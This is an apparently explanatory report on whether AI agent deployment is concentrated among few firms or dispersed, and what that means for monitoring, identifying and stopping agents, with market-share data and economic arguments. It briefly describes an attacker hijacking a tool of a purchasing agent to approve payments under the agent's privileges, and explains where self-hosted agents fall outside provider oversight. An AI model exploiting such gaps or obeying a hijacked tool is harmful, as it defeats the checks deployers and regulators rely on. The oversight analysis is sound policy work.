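# Will AI agents be deployed by many or by few, and can oversight keep up?

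## Who deploys an AI agent, and what oversight requires

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions toward a goal with limited human supervision. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and individuals have begun to run them on their own computers. A few large organisations may end up controlling most of this activity, or many small ones may each control a little. The outcome will affect who can monitor agents, who can trace an agent to its owner, and whom a regulator or court can act against when an agent does damage.

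An AI agent depends on several suppliers. One company may have trained the model, another may own the computers and a third may have written the surrounding program, while the firm that uses the agent may have done none of this. Deployment is *concentrated* at one of these layers if a few organisations control most agent activity there, and *dispersed* if many organisations or individuals each control a small part. One layer can be concentrated while the next is dispersed, so a claim about concentration means little unless it is about a specific layer.

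### How an agent works

Definitions of an AI agent vary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for firms from Singapore's media and technology regulator, says that agents commonly plan and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that the user sets. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), written jointly by four British regulators, distinguishes agents from assistants. A program that looks up live prices and reports them is still an assistant. It becomes an agent when it uses those prices to complete a task of several steps, often by operating other software.

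An AI agent works in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). The model plans, and a program around it turns its written output into actions and the results into text the model can read. That program, together with the code that supplies tools and memory, is the *agent software*.

Suppose a travel firm with ten employees sells group tours and uses an agent to book hotels. An employee asks for eighteen rooms in Porto for three nights in May, at no more than €140 a room. The agent software sends this request to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a search to run on a booking site. The software runs the search and sends back the results, and the model then requests the cancellation terms of two hotels. The exchanges continue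 until the software submits a reservation, pays with the firm's card and reports to the employee. One booking might take a dozen exchanges with the model.

How much harm the agent could do depends largely on what the firm lets it access. IMDA separates the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide when and how to act. An agent that can only read hotel prices can do little damage, however freely it plans. If it can also use the company card, the same planning error costs money. Cyber agencies from five countries state in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine the level of risk.

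### The layers, and who can see or stop what

The *model provider* develops the AI model and offers it to others. Somebody writes the agent software, and the *host* runs the computers on which the model or that software operates. The *deployer*, here the travel firm, is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do. The *user*, here the employee, gives it tasks. A person who runs an agent to manage a private inbox is both deployer and user. The *counterparty* is whoever the agent deals with, here the hotel, the booking site and the bank that handles the payment.

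One company can fill several of these roles, and the travel firm can arrange them in at least three ways.

| Party | Product from one large company | Own copy of the software, rented model | Own copy of the software, open-weight model on the firm's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sees every step; can stop the agent | Sees the model calls; can suspend the account | Sees nothing; cannot stop the agent |
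| Maker of the agent software | Same company as above | Sees nothing unless the software reports back; can only offer updates | As in the previous column |
| Host | Same company as above | The firm hosts the software, the provider hosts the model | The firm |
| Deployer and user | See what the supplier displays; can withdraw permissions | Can see and stop everything on their own machine | As in the previous column |
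| Counterparty | Sees its own dealings; can refuse them | The same | The same |

In the first arrangement, the firm subscribes and the supplier provides the model, software and servers. The employee's request, each search and the final reservation all pass through the supplier's machines, so the supplier can technically record them, whatever its contract allows its staff to read. It can also close the firm's account, or withdraw the payment tool from every customer on the same day. A *control point* is a layer where one actor can observe or stop many agents at once, and this is the clearest example. The travel firm may well know less than the supplier about how its agent works, but it can still cancel the card.

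In the second arrangement, called *self-hosting*, the firm downloads agent software, such as the open-source program OpenClaw, and installs it on an office computer. The firm then opens an account with a model provider and pays for each call to the model. The software's maker can publish a safer version, but the firm may ignore it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model provider receives the input of each call, returns the output and can log both against an account. The provider does not see the agent's tools, the computer they run on or the agent's actions in the outside world. In the travel case, the calls would still reveal a good deal, including the names of the hotels and the model's instruction to reserve. The provider could see whether the reservation went through only if the software sent that result back to the model, and the firm could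 alter the text before sending it. The provider can warn the firm, slow its calls, or suspend or terminate the account. Suspension stops the agent until the firm finds another provider.

The third arrangement replaces the rented model with an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's continuing consent. If the firm runs it on its own machine, no model calls leave the office, so the developer has no account to suspend and no log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the scope of their proposed tracing method. That leaves oversight to the firm, its employee and the counterparties. The booking site can see that a visitor searches quickly and reserves rooms, and the bank can see whose card paid. Either can turn the agent away but cannot stop it from trying elsewhere.

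The term "open-weight" describes how a model is released, not where it runs. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI host open models on their own machines, and Chocron and colleagues treat calls to these models like calls to a proprietary model, since both go to a supplier through an account. A firm without suitable hardware might instead rent a server and install the model there. The server's host could then switch it off, but may not know that an agent is running on it. Being able to download a model for free is also not enough to run a working agent. As Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality*, open weights shift the barrier to computing power and technical skill.

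Knowledge of an agent's risks, like control over the agent, is divided among several parties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while deployers better understand the setting, and that a provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best how they will use a system but may not know of failures that others have found further up the supply chain. For example, a model provider might know that its model sometimes confuses the day and month in a date, but only the travel firm using it knows that a tour group arrives in Porto on 5 June, not 6 May.

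### Agents, deployers and controlling firms

Statements that agents are "everywhere" or "in the hands of a few companies" often run together three different counts.

The first is the number of agents, which is hard to define. Suppose six employees of the travel firm each start a booking at noon. The software launches a separate copy of the agent for each employee, and every copy starts four helpers to search four cities. Thirty agents are then running, and perhaps none will be by evening. Reid and colleagues count each running copy as an agent, because each has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. But one could as reasonably say that the firm has a single agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household whose agent makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and asks whether the original and its copies are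 one agent or eighteen. The copies also bring in agents running on other companies' models, which makes counting harder still. The paper also cites a real model, Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. The number of agents can therefore rise a hundredfold with no increase in the number of people or firms deploying them.

Deployers are easier to count, since they are people and organisations with names. The travel firm is one deployer both at noon on Monday and at night. But counting deployers gives the travel firm the same weight as a bank with fifty thousand agents. Sharp and colleagues treat access to any agent at all and the number of agents someone can run as separate dimensions of inequality.

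The third count is the number of firms that could change or halt the agents, and it often matters most for oversight. If a million firms like this one all rented their models from the same three providers, deployment would be widely dispersed among deployers, but those three companies could together stop every agent. If the same firms switched to open-weight models on their own machines, the numbers of agents and deployers would not change, but nobody at the model layer could stop any of them. This would be true even if every firm had downloaded the same model from the same developer, because the developer could not halt a running copy.

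The services that agents use can also be control points. Sharp and colleagues name cloud providers, financial institutions and major software platforms as gatekeepers, because agents need access to their systems to act. A booking site that handles most hotel reservations could refuse the agents of all million firms, whatever model they run on, if it could recognise them.

### Two measures of concentration

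Economists have standard ways to express how far a few firms dominate a market, and the same arithmetic works for a layer. The simpler measure is the combined share of the largest three firms, the three-firm concentration ratio. The other is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. It approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. American authorities use these thresholds to judge mergers, and there is no particular reason to expect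 a regulator's ability to supervise agents to change at the same figures.

If four providers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the activity in a model layer, the top three have 90 percent between them, and the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If one provider instead holds 80 percent, two hold 5 percent each and ten hold 1 percent each, the top three still have 90 percent, but the index is 6,400 + 25 + 25 + 10 = 6,460. The ratio is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure how the leading firms divide their share. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the hearing on Market Concentration* (2019) gives this limitation as a reason to prefer the index where the data allow it.

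For the million travel firms, the index is very different at the two layers. If the three providers have equal shares, the index at the model layer is about 3,333. If the deployers are also equal in size, each has 0.0001% of the activity, and the index at their layer is 0.01.

Any such calculation first requires two choices. One is what to measure shares of. The OECD lists units produced, units sold, revenue and capacity as possible measures of a firm's activity. For agents, the options include model calls, spending, completed tasks and installed copies, which may give different shares. The other choice is where to draw the market's boundary. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Methodologies to Measure Market Competition* (2022) gives an example of ten separate markets, each with its own monopolist. If the markets are of equal size and are treated as one, the top three firms together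 have only 30 percent. Similarly, if one supplier provided all the agents used by travel firms, another all those used by dentists, and so on through ten trades, a national figure would hide these monopolies.

Concentration also differs from power. The OECD warns that a concentrated market can still be competitive. With agents, a company can also have a large share of a layer and still be unable to see or stop anything there, as is true, for example, of the maker of a popular self-hosted program.

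### The five tasks of oversight

Overseeing AI agents involves several jobs that different people do at different times, and an arrangement that makes one job easy may not help with another.

*Monitoring* means having someone watch what agents do as they do it, with the ability to interpret the activity and step in. (Reid and colleagues reserve the word "oversight" for roughly this task alone.) IMDA describes a scale of how closely humans are involved, from a human directing and approving every step to an agent operating while a human only observes and perhaps audits afterwards. The travel firm might require approval for bookings above €2,000 and let smaller ones go through without it.

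*Identification* connects an action to the agent's deployer. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. They distinguish it from "thick" identity, which sorts agents into separate, lasting units that the law might address directly. A hotel complaining about eighteen phantom reservations needs only thin identity.

*Incident detection* means noticing that something has gone wrong, and it can succeed even when identification fails. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests. The company can see the traffic but can't link it to the account responsible. Detection can also fail within the deployer's own systems. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent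 and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent carries them out. Incidents can also go unnoticed when they are spread across many deployers. Reid and colleagues note that many copies of one design can repeat the same flaw. If a fault causes one wrong booking at each of ten thousand travel firms, every firm may take it for a slip, and only someone who can compare their reports would see the pattern.

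*Enforcement* means making someone stop, repair the fault or pay. It requires a party that the authorities can reach and that has the power to comply. That party need not be the deployer. A model provider that finds the right account can suspend it without learning anything more about its owner, although compensating the hotel would require the owner's name and address.

*Rules for deployers*, or deployment-level rules, are legal duties on whoever puts an agent to work, not on the model provider or the maker of the agent software. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definitions of provider and deployer. Some precautions are hard to assign to anyone but the deployer. The travel firm, for example, decides whether the agent holds the company card. A large bank would have its risk and compliance departments review that decision. Reid and colleagues say that consumers who run agents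 have no such departments and approve their own use. The owner of a ten-person firm may do much the same.

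## How concentrated agent deployment is now

Most published figures on concentration measure something other than agents, such as visitors to an assistant's app or website, the text that developers send through one marketplace, or the customers of one supplier. Because these figures cover different layers and different users, three companies can hold 84% of what a competition authority calls the AI agents sector while open-weight models process most of the text on a large developer marketplace.

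### Consumer assistants

The 84% comes from *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion adopted on 17 July by the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority. It puts OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together at more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May 2026. The authority took the number from a news article about estimates by Sensor Tower, which measures app and web traffic, and does not say there what the percentage is a share of. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) defines the measure as unique users across mobile apps and the web. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates for the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude. These add up to 84.4%, so the French figure is almost certainly based on them.

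The 84% therefore counts people who use an assistant for any purpose. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month counts the same as someone whose assistant answers email and fills in forms all day. The authority calls the whole product an "AI agent" because, it says, chatbots have gradually turned into agents. But it also notes that agents able to complete a purchase were not yet available in France when it published the opinion. Many of the people counted were probably not using the product as an agent.

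Three firms with 84% of the market between them contribute at least 3 × 28² = 2,352 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, because the sum of squared shares is smallest when the shares are equal. With Sensor Tower's actual shares, they contribute 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3², or about 3,026. The other 15.6% adds almost nothing if many small firms divide it and 243 points if one company has all of it, so the index is between about 3,026 and 3,270. Even the minimum from the rounded figure, 2,352, is well above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

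The shares may count some people more than once, since the French authority says it is common to use more than one assistant. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives monthly users of 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives a total of about 2.4 billion each time. If that total is the sum of every assistant's users, which would make the shares add up to 100%, then a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice, and counts equally toward each even if they open Gemini once a month and ChatGPT every hour.

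Use is also concentrated when measured by time instead of users, though the ranking changes. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, replaces Claude in the top three, perhaps because this measure covers only apps and Claude's users are more often on the web. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports average use of about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini, so ChatGPT's share would be larger by time than by users.

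ChatGPT's share has declined steadily since September 2025, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*, and fell below half for the first time in March 2026. In the United States, Huang reports, Claude's share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. When users move from the largest supplier to the next two, the concentration index falls, but a regulator who wanted to reach most users would still need to deal with the same three companies.

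OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent software for ChatGPT, so the concentration here covers both. The deployers are the more than a billion people who use it. The count is little evidence about firms that build their own agents on a rented model, and no evidence about people who run an open-weight model at home. It may also miss some people who use assistants only inside other products, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Word. The French authority found that smaller competitors can enter the market fairly easily but have trouble growing in it.

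### Which models developers choose

Developers who build agents, and firms that run their own copy of the agent software, mostly rent a model and pay by the token. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge for both the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). The travel firm's agent uses input tokens when it reads forty hotel descriptions, and a few output tokens when it writes the instruction to reserve a room. Token counts follow agent activity more closely than counts of app users do, although they also include chat, translation and anything else developers build.

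Much of the public token data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many suppliers' models through one account. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) counted more than 300 models and 60 providers on it in *State of AI*. In late 2025, open-weight models handled roughly a third of its tokens, according to Mozilla research summarised in NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. By about June 2026, the investor Tunguz put the open-weight share at 69.1%, counting only tokens that went to a named open or closed model.

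Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the marketplace processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of them, or 53%. If all six have open weights, as is usual for models from these developers, then open-weight models had a majority even if every other model was closed. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show a similar pattern for the week to 7 December. Only two of the top ten models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, come from the three companies in the French figure. Together they processed about 17 trillion tokens, against 78 trillion for DeepSeek's most popular model.

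Model developers on OpenRouter are at least moderately concentrated by this index, even though open-weight models hold a majority. DeepSeek, the largest developer, publishes its weights, and two of its models processed 80 trillion tokens in the November week, or 38% of the total. Squared, that share adds about 1,470 points to the index before any other developer is counted.

The growth of open-weight models on OpenRouter does not mean that firms have started running models on their own machines, since every token in OpenRouter's rankings went through an account with a supplier. At most, a model's developer might be unable to see the calls if another company hosts the model. The growth does make it easier for firms to leave suppliers altogether, because a firm that has already built its agent around an open-weight model can later download it. But the token counts cannot show how many firms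 have done so.

The lead can also change within weeks. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) ranked a preview model from the Chinese company Tencent first in early September, with 19.7 trillion tokens a week, while DeepSeek's top model had 12.3 trillion. Three months later, DeepSeek's top model had six times that, even after falling 28% in a single week.

OpenRouter is only one part of a much larger market. Its data leave out calls made directly to a model provider, cloud platforms, models on a firm's own premises, and consumer apps and websites, according to Yicai Global. Counting direct calls to OpenAI or Anthropic would raise the share of closed models, while counting models on private machines would raise the share of open ones. Aubakirova and Midha put OpenRouter at just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's own service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion.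 OpenRouter has since grown to around 30 trillion a day, but the French authority cites Google's announcement in May 2026 that it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, over three times OpenRouter's monthly pace in November.

The developers on OpenRouter are also not typical. The marketplace is most useful to people who want to compare prices and change models often. A firm that has settled on one provider has less reason to use an intermediary, and when it signs a contract with that provider, its tokens no longer count in the rankings. This probably makes open-weight models look more popular than they are among all developers, though nobody can say by how much. Lambert (2026), who collects such data professionally, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*

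### Tokens and spending

Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service for sending calls to different models and publishes both customers' spending and their token use. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July 2026 open-weight models accounted for 36% of the tokens but 8.6% of the spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 30% of the tokens and 65% of the spending.

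The difference is mostly due to price. Anthropic's tokens cost on average 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, while DeepSeek's cheapest model cost a sixteenth of the average. According to Vercel, customers first decide what quality a task requires, then look for the cheapest model of that quality. Cheap models get the high-volume work, and expensive ones get tasks where mistakes matter more.

The market looks much more concentrated by spending than by tokens. In July, the four largest developers on Vercel's service had about 30%, 25%, 13% and 11% of tokens. The squares of those shares add up to roughly 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the smaller developers could bring the total to about 2,000 at most, which is close to the American threshold for high concentration. Anthropic's 65% share of spending adds more than 4,200 points by itself. The difference is larger for coding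 agents, which are the largest use on the service by tokens and the closest these data come to covering agents alone. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens for coding, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

Knowing where tokens are used helps more with detecting a fault that repeats across many small tasks. Spending is a better guide to where a serious error might occur if expensive models do the work with the most at stake, as Vercel's account suggests. Neither measure shows what an agent has permission to do, and even an agent running on a very cheap model can hold a company card.

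Open-weight models have quickly gained share in both tokens and spending, though they started much lower in spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts their share of Vercel's tokens at 11% in April and 29% in June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that this share reached 56% in August, the first monthly majority. Their share of spending stayed below 4% until June, then more than doubled in July, almost entirely because of new models from two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. The four largest closed-model developers still received 89% of spending that month, down from at least 93% in every earlier month on record.

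A model type can also have a majority of tokens without being used by a majority of deployers, because a few very heavy users can raise its share substantially. In June, when open-weight models already had 29% of tokens, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research.

Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures don't reflect the discounts that large customers negotiate. Its July count of open-weight models covers only four developers, all Chinese, so it leaves out any open models from OpenAI or Nvidia, for example. Like OpenRouter, the service overrepresents customers who like to switch models. Switching takes one line of code, and among teams with substantial use in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April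 to 11% in July. A regulator who had planned in April around the service's largest suppliers would have left out DeepSeek, whose share rose from less than 1% that month to a quarter in July.

### Business deployers

The data so far describe suppliers. Measuring concentration among the firms that use agents would require each firm's share of agent activity, which no supplier publishes for the whole market. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a regular publication on the company's business customers, comes closest. Each month OpenAI ranks these customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth, which it calls frontier firms, with those between the 45th and 55th percentiles, which it calls typical firms. In January 2026 a user at a frontier firm generated 2.6 times as many output tokens as one at a typical firm, and by June 8.3 times as many.

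The ratio is per user, so it doesn't measure company size or show that a few large companies are taking over. A twelve-person startup whose programmers run agents all day could be in the top tenth, while a bank with a hundred thousand occasional users could be typical. OpenAI also recalculates the ranking every month, so the top firms in June may not be the same ones as in January. Some of the growth in the ratio could come from new heavy users entering the top tenth.

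Suppose OpenAI had a hundred customers with equal numbers of users, ten of them frontier firms and ninety typical. The frontier firms would produce 22% of the output at January's ratio and 48% at June's, yet the index for the hundred firms would rise only from about 120 to 260, far below what economists would call concentrated. With thousands of customers it would be lower still. The gap is good evidence that use has become more uneven, but deployment would be concentrated in a few firms only if the gap were much larger or the frontier firms were also the biggest employers.

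The tokens in this comparison come from chat as well as agents. OpenAI separates the two by product, counting tokens from Codex, its agent for programming and other tasks, as agentic use. In June, Codex generated 64% of the output tokens that business customers produced with Codex and ChatGPT combined. Its share of tasks was likely smaller, because an agent uses far more tokens per task than a chatbot. The French authority cites research in which agentic tasks consumed up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary ones. If that maximum ratio held for output tokens, fewer than one task in 500 could account for the 64%.

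Connecting agents to a firm's own systems is much less common. Plugins in OpenAI's products link an agent to company data and tools, much as the travel firm links its agent to a booking site. In a given week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical firms. OpenAI concludes that many organisations are still using simple chat assistants. OpenAI sells these products and encourages typical firms to use them more, but this finding does not flatter the company.

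Surveys of AI adoption cannot show how concentrated agent deployment is unless they ask about agents. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey reports AI use by size of firm, but its main question covers AI of any kind. A firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot and a firm with fifty thousand agents would both answer yes. A high rate among small firms would therefore show that access is widespread, but not that small firms run much of the agent activity. OpenAI's figures do measure how intensively firms use AI, but they break the results down by industry, not by number of employees, and leave out everyone who uses another provider or hosts a model privately.

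Within firms, agents are spreading beyond the programmers who adopted them early. Between February and June, weekly users of Codex at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and recruiting and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. OpenAI gives no starting numbers, so the departments with the fastest growth may still have few users. If the trend continues, more of the people giving agents tasks will have no technical training, even if the number of firms using agents stays the same.

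### The evidence by layer

There is hardly any usable data on two layers, hosting and self-hosted agent software. The French authority describes cloud services as the most common way to get the computing power a model needs, and a few very large companies sell much of that capacity. Amazon and Microsoft both host other developers' models, but Lambert has not seen either publish how much of that use goes to open models. Copies of self-hosted programs such as OpenClaw appear in token data only through their model calls, and not at all if the model runs on the same machine.

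| Layer | Best measure | Concentrated or dispersed | Direction of change | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and agent software in consumer assistants | Sensor Tower: three firms with 84.4% of users, May 2026 | Concentrated; index above 3,000 | ChatGPT losing share to Gemini and Claude | Counts users of assistants, not agents; may count some people twice |
| Models that developers rent, by tokens | Yicai Global: DeepSeek's two leading models with 38% of OpenRouter's tokens, November 2026 | At least moderately concentrated | Toward open-weight models; the leader changes often | One marketplace, which attracts developers who switch; omits direct use of providers |
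| Models that developers rent, by spending | Vercel: Anthropic with 65% of spending, July 2026 | Concentrated | Slightly less so | One marketplace; list prices, not actual bills |
| Hosts | No market shares; Autorité de la concurrence names cloud services as the most common solution | Probably concentrated | Unknown | Large cloud companies do not publish use by type of model |
| Self-hosted agent software | No market shares | Unknown; each copy is under its deployer's control | Unknown | Copies that also run their own model leave no trace in token data |
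| Business deployers | OpenAI: 8.3 times as many output tokens per user at the top tenth of firms as at typical ones, June 2026 | Probably dispersed, with very uneven use | More uneven between firms; spreading across departments | One supplier's customers; no breakdown by firm size; mixes chat with agents |

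## The argument that deployment will concentrate

Three companies already have most of the users of consumer assistants, while agents in business are probably still spread across many deployers. Economists and competition specialists have given reasons to expect more concentration, both among deployers and among the companies that supply agent software. Their reasons form an argument with four premises. The first is about deployers and the other three are mainly about suppliers, so a reader can accept those three and still reject the first.

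### Premise 1: large organisations become cheaper to run

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy whatever they need on the market. He answered that using the market has costs. A firm that buys a service has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the work. Hiring employees to do the same work avoids those costs, but the firm then has to direct and supervise the employees, which becomes harder as it grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

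Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that many of the limits on a firm's size come from its reliance on people. People can explain only part of what they know, and most would rather work less than their employer wants. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk. A company with ten thousand agents might then need far fewer managers than one with ten thousand employees.

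Agents could also lower a firm's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. As agents work, they generate data that can improve them, and the firm can copy each improvement to all of them at once. A travel company that has learned from a million bookings how to avoid failed reservations would make the next million more cheaply, and a firm with ten thousand bookings could not easily catch up. Hadfield and Koh call this an automation feedback loop. They also cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split up. As keeping unrelated skills in one firm becomes cheaper and different markets start to need similar skills, the economy in the model shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones active in many industries.

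But agents also make market dealings cheaper. Hadfield and Koh themselves expect agents to research products and compare prices, which would make it easier to buy from outsiders. Whether firms grow therefore depends on which falls more, the cost of organizing work internally or the cost of buying it from outsiders.

Suppose a tour company needs many activities done, such as hiring coaches and printing brochures. Organising the first one internally costs €2,000 a year, the second €4,000, the third €6,000 and so on, because each addition makes the company harder to manage. Buying from outside costs €20,000 a year for each activity in searching, negotiating and checking. The tenth activity costs the same either way and every later one costs less to buy, so the company keeps ten in-house and buys the rest.

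| Effect of agents | Cost of organising activity number *n* internally | Cost of using the market | Activities kept in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 × *n* | €20,000 | 10 |
| Internal cost halves | €1,000 × *n* | €20,000 | 20 |
| Both costs halve | €1,000 × *n* | €10,000 | 10 |
| Internal cost halves, market cost falls by three quarters | €1,000 × *n* | €5,000 | 5 |

If both costs halve, the company stays exactly the same size, although everything has become cheaper. If market costs fall faster, it shrinks.

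Market costs may fall more slowly, for two reasons. First, Hadfield and Koh point out that agents still lack the systems of identity and registration that allow strangers to make enforceable contracts. A company that divides work among its own agents doesn't need such contracts. Second, agents can search widely and still choose badly. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI copies of people look for suitable partners on their behalf. When many traits matter, small errors in the copies make them so unreliable that a person does better by meeting two candidates than by sending a copy to search an infinite number. Routine purchases, such as hotel rooms, are easier to compare than partners, so market costs may fall first for those.

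The feedback loop does not depend on Coase's comparison, but it may concentrate the supply of agents rather than their deployment. If the travel company rents its agents, the supplier, rather than the travel company, may learn from the bookings where its contracts allow this. It can then sell the improved agent to small and large deployers alike, so the supplier would gain the advantage. Hadfield and Koh present falling marginal costs as a possibility and give no measurements from firms that use agents. For now, premise 1 is a coherent theory with little evidence for or against it.

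### Premise 2: entry is easy, but growth is not

A company can start selling an agent without training a model. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than 100 models from various developers, and Google's Model Garden offers more than 200. Even very large companies use other developers' models. Amazon built its shopping assistant partly on Anthropic's Claude, and Apple uses models from OpenAI and Google, although both could presumably have afforded to train their own.

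A newcomer that enters this way depends on its model provider to fix any faults in the model, and the provider can raise prices or change the model. The provider often also sells a competing agent. *AI Neutrality* (2026) calls this an inherent conflict of interest and proposes that providers treat all companies building on their models neutrally, much as net neutrality rules were meant to require of broadband companies. A newcomer that uses an open-weight model is less dependent, though the French authority warns that such a model may not be enough to stay competitive in the long run.

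The authority finds that growing is harder than entering the market, and the first difficulty is reaching users. Google can preinstall its Gemini assistant on Android phones, which more than 70% of French smartphone owners have. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta AI is available in WhatsApp, which has three billion users. People who use these products don't need to find or install an assistant, whereas a new company has to persuade each customer to do both. One company told the authority that access to products like these is often a bigger obstacle than model quality.

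Established suppliers also have more data. Their users' questions and reactions show them which answers fail, and Google can draw on its long experience of ranking sources for search. These companies can also pay for material that smaller rivals can't afford. Meta, for example, agreed to license articles from News Corp in a deal estimated at tens of millions of dollars a year. The authority considers the data barrier highest for general-purpose assistants and those that answer questions about the news. In business, a customer's own data may matter more. An agent for the ten-person travel firm needs the firm's hotel contracts and tour dates much more than news articles.

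A supplier also has to pay for computing every time somebody uses an agent, but pays to train the underlying model only once, so running the model can cost far more in total than training it. Studies cited by the authority suggest that running models could take about two thirds of AI computing power in 2026, up from one third in 2023. Tasks with many steps add to this cost because they can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary requests.

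Suppose a new supplier has 100,000 users who each ask ten ordinary questions a month, and each answer costs the supplier a tenth of a cent. Its monthly bill is €1,000. If each user instead requests ten agent tasks, and each task uses 1,000 times as many tokens (the maximum ratio) at the same price per token, the bill is €1 million. Most consumers use free versions, so the supplier would have to find much of that money from sources other than user fees.

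But a cost that rises in proportion to use does not by itself favour large suppliers. A company with a hundred times as many users has a bill roughly a hundred times as high. Large suppliers benefit because they can afford to lose money for longer, and because some own data centres or can negotiate lower prices. A newcomer that charges for each task avoids most of the problem, which is easier with business customers than with consumers who are used to paying nothing. (Compliance with regulation is closer to a fixed cost, and the authority notes that large companies absorb it more easily.)

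OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples to this premise. Neither owned an operating system or a messaging service, yet both are now among the three largest suppliers of assistants. The French authority also finds that assistants lack the direct network effects that helped social media companies grow, because nobody benefits immediately when a friend starts using ChatGPT.

Their routes would be hard to repeat, however. OpenAI was first, and Anthropic reached many of its business customers through other companies' products, including Slack, Microsoft 365 and the large cloud platforms. Anthropic also gets computing power from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, among others. A new company would need similar deals, often with companies that sell competing agents. These two newcomers overtook much larger companies, but the top three suppliers still have 84% of users. Premise 2 is therefore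 well supported for consumer assistants, but less so for specialised business agents, where a supplier can charge from the start and work with the customer's own data.

### Premise 3: platform owners favour their own agents

An agent rearranging a dinner may need to read a calendar, message the guests and open the restaurant's website. A company that owns the phone's operating system, the browser or the messaging service can make these steps easy for its own agent and difficult for others. This premise also concerns who supplies agent software to consumers, but the power comes from controlling a different layer.

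*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a 2026 report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns that agents could concentrate economic and political power in a few companies. Colville (2026) explains the institute's reasoning in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. Since the middle of the year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for the general public. Each hopes to become the one interface through which people shop, book holidays and read the news. Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to products that people already use. Colville lists 29 such products for Google alone, including Android, Chrome, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. He expects that a dominant company could charge merchants high commissions or steer users toward advertisers, because its users would have few alternatives.

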